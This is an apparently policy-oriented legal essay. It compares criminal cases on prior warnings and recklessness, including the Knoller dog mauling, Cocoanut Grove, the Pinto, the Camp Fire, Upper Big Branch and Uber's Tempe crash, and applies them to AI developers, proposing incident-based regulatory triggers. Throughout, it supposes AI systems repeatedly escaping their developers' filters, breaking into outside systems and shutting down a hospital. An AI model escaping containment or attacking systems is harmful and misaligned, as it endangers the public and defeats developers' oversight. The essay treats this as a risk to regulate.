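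A century later, the Court held that a law about risk was too vague. Under federal law, a felon who had a gun faced up to ten years in prison, but at least 15 if he had three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". The definition included any felony that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". One of Samuel Johnson's three convictions was for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun. Judges had to imagine an ordinary case of that crime and estimate how dangerous it would be, without considering what Johnson had done with the gun.

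After trying to explain this clause in four cases since 2007, the U.S. Supreme Court gave up and struck it down in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). The government had warned that this would endanger dozens of criminal laws that use phrases such as "substantial risk". Justice Antonin Scalia replied for the majority that it would not, because almost all of those laws require judging how risky a particular defendant's conduct was on a particular occasion. He quoted Holmes in support.

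Recklessness is on the safe side of that line because jurors in an AI case would judge the test that the developer ran, including the filter it used and the warnings it had received. The awareness requirement also partly addresses the problem of fair notice, since a person who consciously disregards a substantial risk has noticed the danger. But an executive may know that a test is risky, honestly think the risk is justified, and learn from the verdict that the jury disagrees.

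The law in *Johnson* set a clear threshold of three convictions, but judges spent years disagreeing about which convictions to count. A rule based on ten AI incidents would have the same problem unless it defined "incident" clearly enough to settle, for example, whether an escape attempt blocked by the filter counts.

### A number that could work for AI

A number would be more useful for AI if it determined when a developer had to act. SB 53 directs a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions of who is covered. The factors it must consider include whether developers can tell in advance that a definition covers them, how simple this is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A number that triggers a duty should meet the same tests.

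An unclear trigger led to a dispute in February 2026. OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards for models with "high" cybersecurity risk, and SB 53 obliged the company to follow its framework. OpenAI put a new coding model in that category. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused the company of releasing the model without the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure that ability.

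Verification is another weakness. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group ARI, says that enforcement of SB 53 depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If developers counted their own incidents, a trigger based on those counts would need outside inspectors with access to the logs.

With those problems in mind, a workable scheme might look like this:

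- **One break-in to an outside system:** the developer reports it to a regulator within three days, even if nobody was hurt.
- **Three break-ins in a year, or more than one per 1,000 hacking tests:** outside experts review how the developer runs its tests.
- **A second break-in through a fault the developer has already reported:** the developer pauses that kind of test until the experts confirm a repair.

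The figures are only illustrations, and a regulator could adjust them as MSHA has. The first trigger would have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

Each time a developer reached a trigger, the regulator could send a notice to a named executive, who would have to sign for it. Suppose an executive signs a notice that orders a pause but lets the tests continue, and the next system breaks into a hospital. Prosecutors would not have to show that she had read an engineer's email, because they would have her signature on a description of the danger. She could still say that her engineers had repaired the fault and that she believed the notice was out of date. Jurors might accept that, but they would probably ask why she hadn't told the regulator.

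The law could also penalise her company for ignoring the pause, without proof of harm or recklessness. It should state that staying below a trigger is no defence to a charge of recklessness. Otherwise a developer that had two break-ins by June might think it could safely risk another in January.

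## Dog attacks, a nightclub fire and drunk driving

Juries have convicted people of homicide over dogs that had caused about thirty earlier incidents, and over a dog that had never attacked anyone. These cases are ordinary criminal law's closest parallel to an AI system that repeatedly escapes its developer's control. The owners did not want anyone hurt, and the animals acted on their own, as in Jack Nelson's tiger comparison.

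### Two dogs on the sixth floor

In 2000 two married lawyers, Marjorie Knoller and Robert Noel, took two dogs into their San Francisco apartment. Bane weighed 150 pounds and Hera 130. Both were Presa Canarios, a breed used for guarding and fighting, and they came from a scheme by two prison gang members to breed the dogs for sale.

In *The People v. Marjorie Knoller* (2007), the California Supreme Court describes the warnings Knoller received before either dog moved in. Janet Coumbs, who had been keeping the dogs, told her that they had killed sheep, and later that one of them, Hera, should be shot. Donald Martin, a vet for 49 years, vaccinated the dogs and wrote in a letter enclosed with his bill that they had no training or discipline and "would be a liability in any household". He added that they reminded him of a recent attack by large dogs in which a boy lost his arm. Knoller thanked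 him and said she would tell her client.

Hera arrived at the end of April and Bane in September. By late January there had been about 30 incidents in which the dogs were out of control or threatened people or other dogs. In some, the dogs just ran loose down the hall, but others were much more serious. Hera bit a neighbour, and when he told the couple, Noel replied, "Um, interesting." One of the dogs lunged with bared teeth at the stomach of a woman who was eight months pregnant. Both dogs charged a postal carrier, who hid behind his cart, and on another day they came within a foot of a six-year-old boy walking to school. When Noel tried to break up a dog fight, Bane bit his finger so badly that he needed surgery.

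Neighbours and a dog trainer suggested muzzles, training and a choke collar, but the couple ignored the advice. Knoller admitted in a letter to one of the prisoners that she was not strong enough to handle Bane.

On January 26, 2001, she took Bane, unmuzzled, up to the roof. By her account, when they came back he dragged her across the lobby towards Diane Whipple, who lived on the same floor and had just opened her door. Hera ran out to join him. Whipple suffered more than 77 wounds and died shortly after reaching the hospital. One of the dogs had bitten Whipple's hand the month before.

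A jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder and involuntary manslaughter. Noel, who was out at the time, did not face a murder charge, but the jury convicted him of manslaughter too.

### One test too strict and one too lax

To prove murder, the prosecution had to show implied malice, meaning that Knoller knew she was endangering life and consciously disregarded the danger. The trial judge, James Warren, was sure the incidents had given the couple some idea that the dogs would hurt somebody one day. But he thought murder required Knoller to know there was a high probability of someone dying. He found most of her testimony scripted, but he believed her when she pounded the table and said she'd had no idea the dog could do such a thing. He ordered a new trial on the murder charge. He also said he was troubled that Noel, whom he considered more to blame, had never faced that charge.

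An appeals court reversed him. It thought it was enough that Knoller had known the dogs might seriously injure someone.

The California Supreme Court rejected both tests. The defendant must be aware of endangering another person's life, "no more, and no less".

Suppose Knoller had thought there was a 5 percent chance that Bane would kill a neighbour that year. Judge Warren's test would have cleared her of murder because she did not think a death was likely, but a jury could have convicted her under the Supreme Court's test. Suppose instead that she had been certain Bane would bite somebody badly but believed he could never kill. She would have been guilty of murder under the appeals court's test but not under the Supreme Court's.

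The justices sent the case back for the trial court to reconsider Knoller's request for a new trial. Judge Charlotte Woolard, who had taken over the case, denied the request in August 2008 and sentenced Knoller to 15 years to life, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Knoller v. Miller* (2014). An appeals court upheld the judgment in 2010, and Knoller's later federal challenges failed. Prosecutors called Knoller's conviction California's first for murder over a dog mauling, according to CBS News' *Prison For Woman Whose Dog Killed Neighbor*.

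### What thirty incidents proved

The California Supreme Court mentioned the figure of 30 only once, when it described the facts. It did not use the figure to explain what implied malice requires, nor did it suggest that 20 incidents would have been too few.

The incidents mattered because they made it very hard to believe Knoller's claim that she thought the dogs were harmless. She testified that the dogs didn't need a trainer and that virtually all the witnesses to the incidents were lying.

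However, nobody had died in any of the thirty incidents, so while they were excellent evidence that she knew the dogs would hurt someone, they were weaker evidence that she knew the dogs might kill. The dead sheep, the vet's letter about the maimed boy and her admission that she couldn't handle a 150-pound dog help to show that she knew this.

Noel had the same record of thirty incidents and had seen many of them himself. But the Supreme Court thought prosecutors were entitled to charge Knoller and not Noel with murder, because she decided to take an unmuzzled dog that she could not control through a building where they were likely to meet people.

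Suppose an AI system had escaped from thirty tests, then escaped from another and shut down a hospital, and a patient died. Prosecutors who charged reckless manslaughter would have to prove that a defendant had realised that an escape might kill someone, not just that the system could escape. The person at greatest legal risk would probably be whoever knowingly approved the last test, even if someone else had read more of the incident reports.

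### A dog with no history of attacking people

In 1987, Michael Berry's pit bull, Willy, killed James Soto, a two-year-old neighbour, in Morgan Hill, California. Willy had never attacked a person before. Prosecutors still charged Berry with murder because someone had trained the dog to fight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pit Bull’s Owner Charged With Murder Over Attack*.

Berry bought Willy from a breeder of fighting dogs, who told him that the dog had an exceptionally hard bite (Quimbee's *Berry v. Superior Court*, a summary for law students). He conditioned Willy on a treadmill and warned James's uncle that the dog was "vicious and dangerous" (California Court of Appeal, *The People v. Michael Patrick Berry*, 1991). He kept Willy on a six-foot chain beside the house, in front of a marijuana patch, but anyone could walk in from the lawn. James wandered off while his mother was attending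 to his brother, and reached the dog.

In March 1989 an appeals court ruled that Berry could stand trial for murder (Los Angeles Times, *Murder Trial for Dog Owner*, 1989). Two months later the state's Supreme Court ordered that opinion removed from the official reports, so lawyers can't cite it as precedent. The jury acquitted Berry of murder but convicted him of involuntary manslaughter (Los Angeles Times, *Man Guilty in Pit Bull’s Killing of Boy*). In California that crime requires only criminal negligence, so the jurors did not have to agree that Berry had realised Willy might kill a child.

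Berry's case is a better guide than Knoller's to the first time an AI developer's system breaks into a computer. Berry knew from his dog's breeding and training what it could do, and a developer can learn similar things about a system before anyone connects it to the internet. Engineers who have trained a system to find and exploit weaknesses in other computers, and have measured how well it does so, can hardly claim they had no warning because it had not yet broken into anything.

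A dog's lack of previous attacks can still help the defence. Jurors in another prosecution, over the death of Cash Carson, acquitted the defendant because the dog had never attacked a person before, according to Dog Bite Law's *The Essence of the Defense*. This is a lawyer's explanation, and the jurors may have had other reasons.

An owner whose dogs have a history of aggression can be convicted of murder even if he was absent when they killed someone. Alex Jackson, a marijuana grower, used pit bulls as guard dogs. They had run loose several times and threatened or injured people before they killed Pamela Devitt. Dog Bite Law's *Death As Second Degree Murder* reports that a jury convicted Jackson of murder even though he was not there. Likewise, engineers who leave a dangerous AI system running overnight could not defend themselves just by showing that they were asleep when it escaped.

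### Locked doors at the Cocoanut Grove

On the evening of November 28, 1942, a 16-year-old bar boy at the Cocoanut Grove nightclub in Boston lit a match to see a light bulb. The flame apparently ignited an artificial palm tree, and the fire spread quickly through the club, killing nearly 500 people.

Barnett Welansky, who owned and ran the club, had been in the hospital for twelve days when the fire broke out. In *Commonwealth v. Welansky* (1944), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court nevertheless upheld his conviction on 19 counts of manslaughter and his sentence of 12 to 15 years in prison.

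The case against Welansky was mainly about the exits. The emergency door at the top of the basement stairs had a bar that was supposed to open it from inside, but staff regularly locked it with a key kept in an office desk. The court observed that customers could otherwise have left through it without paying. A coat rack blocked another door. The double doors that Welansky called the principal emergency exit were hidden behind a second pair of doors, with dining tables in front. He had ordered staff to keep a service door locked. Firefighters and others forced open two locked doors and found many bodies piled inside.

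The club had been open for about nine years, and the court mentioned no earlier fire. Witnesses' estimates add up to between 900 and 1,150 customers that night, though by Welansky's own figures the club had room for 775 at most. It had held even bigger crowds before. Those safe evenings were very weak evidence about the exits, because nobody had needed to escape.

Welansky's lawyers argued that he could not be guilty if somebody else had started the fire. The court disagreed, because fire is an "ever present danger" in a place open to the public. The prosecution only had to prove that he had recklessly disregarded his customers' safety in the event of a fire, whatever started it. An AI developer could expect a similar answer if it argued that its system had decided by itself to attack. If the staff knew that the system might try to escape, jurors would want to know what they had done to contain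 it.

The court called the Massachusetts standard for recklessness "at once subjective and objective". It was enough that an ordinary person would have realised the danger, so the jurors did not have to decide what Welansky had actually thought.

Under the *Model Penal Code*, prosecutors would have had to prove that the nightclub owner was aware of the risk. They would have had some evidence, since he had ordered the service door locked and had evidently thought about which exit people would use in an emergency. But he testified that while he was in hospital he "knew it would be all right".

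Even the Massachusetts standard had limits. The club's wiring was defective, but nobody showed that Welansky knew or should have known this, or that the defect had contributed to the deaths, so the court said the wiring could not lawfully have been the basis for a conviction. The missing fire doors, which the city-approved plans had called for, were not enough on their own to make him reckless, though jurors could consider them with the other evidence.

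### From a near miss to a signed warning

In January 1979 Robert Watson drank a lot of beer at a bar in Redding, California, and later drove through a red light. He avoided another car only by skidding to a stop in the middle of the intersection. Then he drove off at high speed and hit a Toyota at another intersection, killing the driver and her six-year-old daughter. Experts estimated that he had been driving at 84 mph in a 35 mph zone before he braked.

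In *People v. Watson* (1981), the California Supreme Court reinstated a murder charge that two lower courts thought the evidence could not support. Watson had driven to the bar, so he must have known he would have to drive again afterwards. He had also just had a near miss and gone back to speeding. The court did not mention any earlier conviction.

The justices said the prosecution would have to prove that Watson had actually appreciated the risk, and warned that this might be difficult. Chief Justice Rose Bird dissented because she feared that anyone who drove to a social event, had a few drinks and got into a fatal accident on the way home could now face a murder charge.

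California law now gives prosecutors some help with proving awareness. *Vehicle Code section 23593* requires judges to tell everyone convicted of drunk driving that driving drunk is "extremely dangerous to human life", and that they can be charged with murder if they do it again and somebody dies. The Marin County Superior Court's *DUI Advisement of Rights, Waiver and Plea Form* (2026) includes the warning for defendants to initial.

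The warning describes the danger that prosecutors have to prove the driver knew about. Knoller's case made clear that knowing about a danger of injury is not enough for murder. A driver who has initialled a statement about human life can't easily claim to have expected only injuries. A regulator's notices to AI executives would have to be equally specific, because a notice that a system might steal passwords would not prove that the executive knew the system might kill someone.

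Prosecutors also use earlier convictions to show that a driver knew the risks. Leylani Simmons already had convictions for reckless driving and drunk driving when she drove drunk, tried to escape the police and overturned her car, killing her passenger. Prosecutors argued that her record showed she knew the risks, and a jury convicted her of murder (California Court of Appeal's *The People v. Leylani Simmons* (2016)). The evidence doesn't have to involve alcohol. In another case before the California Court of Appeal, a driver named Doaifi had received five speeding citations, attended traffic school twice and admitted to a traffic judge that speeding was dangerous. A jury convicted him of murder after a fatal collision. He appealed, arguing that this history didn't prove he knew speeding endangered life.

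The number of earlier convictions does not decide these cases. Steven Ricardi had at least six drunk-driving convictions, including one for a crash that injured another driver, when he crossed the centre of a highway and killed someone. In *People v. Ricardi* (1990), the California Court of Appeal still reversed his murder conviction because the trial judge had not told jurors that Ricardi might have been too drunk to form malice. California has since abolished that defence to implied malice. Conversely, LexPlug's *People v. Moore* summarises a decision that a driver can have implied malice without earlier citations or a near miss, because jurors must consider all the circumstances.

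Judges sometimes keep a defendant's record from the jury because jurors may convict someone merely for being a repeat offender. In New Jersey Courts' *State of New Jersey vs. Carlos B*, an appeals court upheld a judge's decision to exclude two drunk-driving convictions from a vehicular homicide trial. One reason was that New Jersey law already lets jurors infer recklessness from a driver's drunkenness, so prosecutors needed the earlier convictions less.

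### Blanks and a live round

Earlier incidents can also warn people about a different danger from the one that later kills someone. In October 2021, on the New Mexico set of the film *Rust*, a revolver held by the actor Alec Baldwin fired a live bullet that killed the cinematographer, Halyna Hutchins, and wounded the director. Guns had gone off accidentally on the set at least twice in the preceding days, but those had fired blanks. The state's workplace safety agency found that managers had known about these discharges and failed to act.

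The earlier discharges were a good reason to stop filming and check how the crew handled guns. They were much weaker evidence that anyone knew there was live ammunition on the set. Blanks can also kill, but usually only at very close range. An AI developer would be in a similar position if its system had repeatedly escaped onto harmless public websites and then broke into a hospital's computers. Its staff would have known that the system could get out, but not necessarily that it would attack anything.

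A jury convicted the film's armourer, Hannah Gutierrez-Reed, of involuntary manslaughter in March 2024, and a judge sentenced her to 18 months in prison. Her job included checking the ammunition. Under New Mexico law, the jurors could convict her if she should have known of the danger and had wilfully disregarded other people's safety. They did not have to find that the earlier discharges had made her aware of the danger. The first assistant director pleaded no contest to negligent use of a deadly weapon. A judge dismissed the case against Baldwin during his trial because the prosecution had withheld evidence, so no jury decided whether he was guilty.

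### How far the comparison with AI goes

| Defendant | Earlier incidents | Did the conviction require awareness of the danger? | Most serious conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knoller | About 30 | Yes, of a danger to life | Murder |
| Simmons | Convictions for reckless driving and drunk driving | Yes, of a danger to life | Murder |
| Gutierrez-Reed | At least two accidental discharges of blanks | No | Involuntary manslaughter |
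| Berry | No attacks on people | No | Involuntary manslaughter |
| Welansky | No fire mentioned | No | Manslaughter |

Berry and Welansky show that prosecutors can win without any earlier incident, but neither jury had to find that the defendant had noticed the danger. Both defendants whose convictions did require awareness had plenty of warning. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and the law doesn't require earlier incidents for either kind of charge. But the cases suggest that an AI developer's record would matter most where the charge requires actual awareness, as recklessness normally does.

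In most of these cases, the defendant also had no good reason to skip an easy precaution. Knoller could have used a muzzle, Berry could have put up a proper fence, and Welansky could have unlocked his doors. None of them could plausibly claim that the public benefited from the risk. An AI developer might be able to, so its trial could involve a serious argument about whether the risk was justified, which was mostly absent from these cases.

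The danger in these cases was also easy to see. Anybody in Knoller's building could tell that a snarling 150-pound dog was dangerous, and jurors did not need an expert to explain why a locked fire exit was. The evidence that an AI system is about to escape may be a few lines in a log, and engineers can honestly disagree about what those lines mean, so written warnings from colleagues matter more.

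Nelson's tiger is a misleading comparison because everyone knows what tigers do, so the prosecution would hardly need to prove that the owner knew. Most dogs never seriously hurt anyone, so the prosecution has to show what the owner knew about a particular dog. AI systems are more like dogs, because most of them write emails and computer code without attacking anyone. However, Bane was the same dog in January as in December, whereas developers replace their systems every few months. Thirty escapes by an old system may be weak evidence about a new one that the developer has trained differently, or may understate the danger if the new one is better at hacking.

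It was also fairly clear who was in control. Knoller was holding the leash, and Welansky dominated his company so completely that the court treated its business as his own. The jury acquitted his brother and an employee who had taken over some of his duties during Welansky's illness. AI developers divide their work among many more people. The *Rust* case is closer to this, and it ended in one trial conviction, one plea and one dismissal.

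Finally, somebody died in each of these cases. Most of the charges were for homicide, which prosecutors could not charge over an AI break-in that only exposed passwords. If Bane had only torn Whipple's coat, prosecutors could not have charged Knoller with murder or manslaughter, even though the thirty earlier incidents and her knowledge of her dogs would have been the same.

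## Companies accused over products, power lines, mines and test cars

Marjorie Knoller was holding the leash when her dog attacked, but in a large company, such as an AI developer, dozens of people may contribute to a dangerous decision over many years. Five well-known corporate cases ended in an acquittal, a set of guilty pleas, a misdemeanour conviction, a decision not to charge the company, and the death of the main suspect. The number of earlier incidents explains little of the difference in outcomes. It mattered more whether anyone could trace the warnings to a particular person, how that person had responded, and which crimes prosecutors could charge.

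### Forty-one days in Indiana

On August 10, 1978, a van hit a 1973 Ford Pinto from behind on a road in northern Indiana. The Pinto burst into flames, and the three teenagers in it, Judy, Lyn and Donna Ulrich, died. The van's driver faced no charges. In September a grand jury indicted Ford on three counts of reckless homicide under a 1977 law that let Indiana charge corporations with crimes, according to the Fulton County Post.

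The Pinto was already notorious for its fuel tank, which sat behind the rear axle, where a collision could rupture it. In May 1978 federal investigators had linked 27 deaths to rear-end crashes in which Pintos leaked fuel or caught fire, and in June Ford had announced a recall.

According to WRTV's *1980*, the prosecutor, Michael Cosentino, argued that Ford's managers had deliberately chosen profit over human life. The Christian Science Monitor's *Jury deliberates in Ford Pinto case* (1980) described the jurors' task as deciding whether Ford had knowingly sold a defective car.

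Their task was much narrower. Ford had built the car in 1973, before Indiana's law existed, and a state cannot punish conduct that was not a crime at the time. The judge therefore limited the question of recklessness to whether Ford had been too slow about the recall in the 41 days before the crash. He also excluded many of the internal Ford documents the prosecution had hoped to use.

This suited the defence, because Ford had announced the recall before the crash. Ford argued that it had done everything possible to carry the recall out. The Ulrich family received their notice early in 1979. Ford also argued that the Pinto's fuel tank was no worse than those of other small cars, and that any criminal blame belonged to the van's driver.

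The jury acquitted Ford in March 1980. Jurors later indicated that they thought it had been negligent, but not badly enough to be convicted under Indiana's homicide law.

The 27 deaths were good evidence that Ford knew about the danger by the summer of 1978, but they did not show what else it could have done in 41 days. Ford's response to the warnings and the timing of the law seem to have decided the outcome, because a jury able to judge the company's decisions since the early 1970s would have heard a very different case.

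New AI laws would raise the same problem. If a state made it a crime in 2027 to keep using an AI system that is prone to escape, it could not punish a developer for releasing one in 2026. Jurors would have to judge what the developer did after the law took effect. A developer that was already withdrawing the system would have a defence much like Ford's.

### A hook that belonged to nobody

Early on November 8, 2018, an iron hook broke on a transmission tower in northern California. The live wire it held swung against the steel tower and showered molten metal onto the dry grass, starting a fire. Within an hour and a half the fire had reached Paradise, a town of about 26,000 people seven miles away, and it went on to destroy the town.

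The tower belonged to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which pleaded guilty in June 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one count of unlawfully causing a fire. The death toll was 85, according to KQED's *PG&E Pleads Guilty to Involuntary Manslaughter in Deadly Camp Fire*, but prosecutors charged only the deaths they considered a direct result of the fire.

The Butte County district attorney set out the evidence in a report, which The Utility Reform Network (2020), a consumer group, attached to a filing with state regulators. PG&E had learned about worn hooks in stages:

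- **1987:** A crew found grooves in the hooks on another surviving part of the same original power line, and in the plates from which they hung. The company's laboratory photographed them and suggested that the wind had been swinging the load back and forth.
- **2010:** Consultants recommended climbing inspections every three to five years and tests on a sample of the oldest towers. PG&E adopted no new inspection policy for its oldest lines. A senior director later said that the company had not trusted the consultants' data.
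- **2011:** An engineer saw photographs of similar wear on a different line and recommended a new plate.
- **June 2018:** The laboratory examined worn plates from a third line and estimated that they would last 97 to 100 years. Nobody ordered a check of old hooks and plates elsewhere.

The hook that broke less than five months later was at least 97 years old.

PG&E also had a long record of fires. In 2015 and 2016, failures of its equipment started more than 80 a year, or roughly one for every 26,000 of its more than two million poles and towers. Nobody could have learned from that total that a particular hook was about to break. The laboratory's estimate came much closer to such a warning, although it concerned plates on another line.

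The manslaughter charges, like the one pit bull owner Michael Berry was convicted of, required only criminal negligence, but the charge of causing a fire required recklessness. By pleading guilty to that charge, PG&E admitted that it had known about a substantial and unjustifiable risk of fire and ignored it.

It is much less clear who at PG&E had known. The district attorney believed the wear had been visible for at least 50 years and that scores of employees should have been able to see it, but none had recorded it. Committees made many of the decisions. The division that maintained towers and the one that maintained wires each seemed to assume the other was looking after the hooks. Prosecutors thought it would be almost impossible to prove that someone who made a decision in 1995 had known it would create a risk of a catastrophic fire more than 20 years later, so they charged no individual.

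They charged the company anyway, on the basis that "the corporation as an entity is tasked with that knowledge". That sounds like the collective knowledge theory, which the highest court in Massachusetts rejected in the nursing home case. PG&E's lawyers could have challenged it at trial, but the company pleaded guilty, so no court had to decide whether what its employees separately knew amounted to recklessness by the company.

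The district attorney didn't treat every missed chance to prevent the fire as a crime. Two days before it, PG&E had warned about 70,000 customers that it might cut their power because of high winds. Its shutoff programme did not cover lines of this voltage, and investigators found no evidence that leaving them out was reckless or criminally negligent.

The maximum fine was $10,000 for each death and $50,000 for the fire, or $890,000 in total. Additional penalties raised this to about $3.5 million. Fortune's *PG&E dodges 90 years in jail for fire because it’s not a person* (2020) gives $4 million, which also includes money towards the cost of the investigation. Judge Michael Deems said that a person would have faced 90 years in prison for the same crimes, Courthouse News reported. PG&E had already agreed to a $13.5 billion settlement with the victims of this and earlier fires, so the criminal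 fine added almost nothing to what the disaster cost it.

An AI developer's internet filter could become the equivalent of the hook if the team that built it and the team that ran the tests each thought the other was checking it. Prosecutors could then have a strong case that the company was careless, but no case against anyone who worked there.

### "Cheaper to break the safety laws"

An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners on April 5, 2010. The mine belonged to Massey Energy, whose chief executive was Don Blankenship. In *US v. Donald Blankenship*, Wynn (2017) wrote for a federal appeals court that inspectors had found 549 violations at the mine in 2009. Many concerned poor ventilation and a build-up of combustible material, both of which contributed to the explosion.

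Prosecutors could not connect the danger at PG&E to any one person. At Massey, however, Blankenship received daily reports of the violations, and from mid-2009 a senior safety official also warned him about the risks they posed. The Department of Justice names the official as Bill Ross, who testified at the trial.

There was also evidence of how Blankenship responded. He told the man in charge of the mine that it was "cheaper to break the safety laws" and accept the penalties than to comply. He had a section of the mine reopened without a legally required airway. Employees told him that understaffing was causing many of the violations, but Massey cut staff there less than two months before the explosion. Blankenship supervised the mine so closely that he would have had to approve the cut.

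The appeals court described the evidence in the way most favourable to the prosecution, as courts do after a conviction. But the jurors also heard Chris Blanchard, who had run the mine, testify under cross-examination that he had not conspired with Blankenship to break safety laws.

Prosecutors accused Blankenship of conspiring to violate mine safety laws and to defraud safety regulators, and of misleading investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission about Massey's safety record. They did not charge him with killing anyone, so they did not have to prove that he had caused the explosion. In December 2015 the jury convicted him only of conspiring to violate safety laws, a misdemeanour. He received the maximum sentence, a year in prison and a $250,000 fine. The charges he defeated could have brought decades in prison.

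Massey itself never went on trial. Another coal company, Alpha Natural Resources, bought it in 2011 and avoided prosecution by agreeing to pay about $209 million, much of it for safety improvements and for the miners' families.

Blankenship's appeal matters more to repeated incidents than his trial does. The law required a "wilful" violation, and the trial judge had told jurors that reckless disregard was enough. Blankenship's lawyers objected that this let the jury convict a man who had wanted fewer violations. Judge Wynn compared him to a driver who knows the brakes don't work and is responsible even without wanting to hurt anyone.

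Coal industry groups argued that violations are unavoidable in mining and so can't prove a guilty mind. Wynn answered by citing an earlier case about a gun dealer who kept making mistakes on official forms. A few mistakes might be innocent, but if they continue or increase despite repeated warnings from officials, then "at some point" it is fair to infer that the dealer does not care about the law.

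Wynn did not say where that point lies, and the reasoning requires not only repetition but also that someone warned the defendant, who then carried on. A count alone would also have been a poor way to choose whom to prosecute. Upper Big Branch ranked third among American mines for serious safety citations in the 15 months before the explosion, so the executives of two other mines would have come ahead of Blankenship.

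The ruling is an imperfect guide to recklessness under the *Model Penal Code* because the jury instructions defined reckless disregard more loosely than the Code does. Under the instructions, a defendant acted with reckless disregard if he closed his eyes to a safety standard, or was deliberately indifferent to it, when he "should have known" about it. The evidence of Blankenship's actual knowledge was strong enough that the difference may not have mattered, but the verdict does not show that the jurors would have convicted him under the Code's stricter definition.

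### Thirty-seven crashes and a bent post

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down towards it 23 times in the three minutes before the crash.

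The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves. That was in about a year and a half. The details, in NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, are much less alarming:

| What happened | Number |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the test car from behind | 25 |
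| Another vehicle sideswiped the test car | 8 |
| A passing pedestrian damaged the test car while it was stopped | 2 |
| The test car hit a bent post that was sticking into its lane | 1 |
| The operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car | 1 |

Only the collision with the post involved a car that hit something while driving itself. None of the 37 was much like the crash that killed Herzberg. (The 25 rear-end crashes might still have been worth investigating, since a car that brakes unpredictably is easy to run into.)

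Five days before Herzberg's death, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit, warned the unit's top executives that the software was dangerous and the operators were badly trained, according to Efrati's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents" and that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, Fortune (2018) reported.

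That would be about 14 cases of damage in one month, while the NTSB listed 37 incidents over 18 months. Both could be right if Miller also counted minor scrapes and cars under human control. Either way, his email was better evidence of awareness than the list, because in it he warned the people who could have stopped the tests, although they had only five days to act on it.

The most damaging evidence in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) concerns decisions that Uber had made before any warning from Miller:

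- The software took no account of pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although operators said they met such people routinely.
- When the software detected an emergency, it held back its planned braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. If maximum braking could not prevent a collision, it slowed the car gradually and sounded an alert.
- Uber switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the car was driving itself. Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, suggested that this braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the crash.
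- In the autumn of 2017 Uber reduced the number of people in each car from two to one.

Uber was relying on that one person, and it had reason to doubt that operators were always watching. Managers rarely checked the videos from inside the cars, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Those violations were more relevant to Herzberg's death than the 37 crashes were.

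Uber's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times, which its defenders could cite in its favor. But an unknown share of those trips had two people in the car, so they are weaker evidence about the safety of trips with one person.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors. By law, the agency's job is to prevent accidents, not to decide who is liable for them.

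Prosecutors had already decided not to charge Uber, as Digital Trends noted. Sheila Polk, the top prosecutor in another Arizona county, took the case because the local office had a conflict of interest. In March 2019 she wrote that she saw no basis for holding the company criminally liable, but she did not give detailed reasons. The NTSB published its findings eight months later.

Causation may have been the main obstacle to prosecuting Uber, because the operator should have been watching the road but wasn't when the car hit and killed Herzberg. Another person's carelessness does not automatically excuse a company. In 2025, a civil jury held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash in which the driver was also at fault. But jurors in a criminal trial could blame the careless person instead of the company.

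Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. In Arizona endangerment requires recklessness, while negligent homicide requires only criminal negligence. Vasquez therefore admitted to a worse state of mind than the original charge required, in exchange for a conviction that did not hold her responsible for the death. Because her plea was part of a bargain, it should not be read as a finding about what she had been thinking.

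AI developers also assign people to watch their systems. If an engineer were watching television while a system hacked into a hospital's network, the developer would surely blame the engineer. Prosecutors would want to know whether managers had seen other engineers do the same and kept relying on them.

### A bang near the surface

On June 18, 2023, the submersible *Titan* imploded on its way down to the wreck of the *Titanic*, killing all five people on board. The pilot was Stockton Rush, chief executive of OceanGate, the company that built and operated the submersible.

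Rush had received warnings for more than five years. In January 2018 OceanGate's director of marine operations, David Lochridge, wrote a report criticising the safety of the carbon-fibre hull, and the company dismissed him. Two months later more than three dozen people from the submersible industry signed a letter warning that OceanGate's experimental approach could end in catastrophe. In 2019 the company found a crack in *Titan*'s first hull and had to replace it.

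The most important warning came in July 2022, when the people on board *Titan* heard a loud bang as it returned from its 80th dive. OceanGate had fitted the new hull with sensors to detect damage, and their readings changed after that dive. Rush said this was because the hull had shifted in its frame. *Titan* went back to the *Titanic* within days and spent the following winter outdoors in Canada.

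In their August 2025 report, U.S. Coast Guard investigators said they believed that the bang was the sound of layers in the hull separating, and that OceanGate had failed to investigate it properly. They concluded that Rush's negligence contributed to the deaths of the other four people. If he had survived, they would probably have referred the case to the Department of Justice, and he might have faced criminal charges.

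This is an official opinion about possible crimes, and no court has tested it. Rush could not answer it. His lawyers might have argued that a man who boards his own submersible does not expect it to implode. That would have been reasonable but not a complete defence, because people sometimes knowingly take substantial risks with their own lives.

Prosecutors might not have needed to prove that he was aware of the risk. The federal seaman's manslaughter statute covers captains whose negligence kills someone, and courts have generally held that ordinary negligence is enough. The Pinto and Camp Fire prosecutions had to meet a higher standard.

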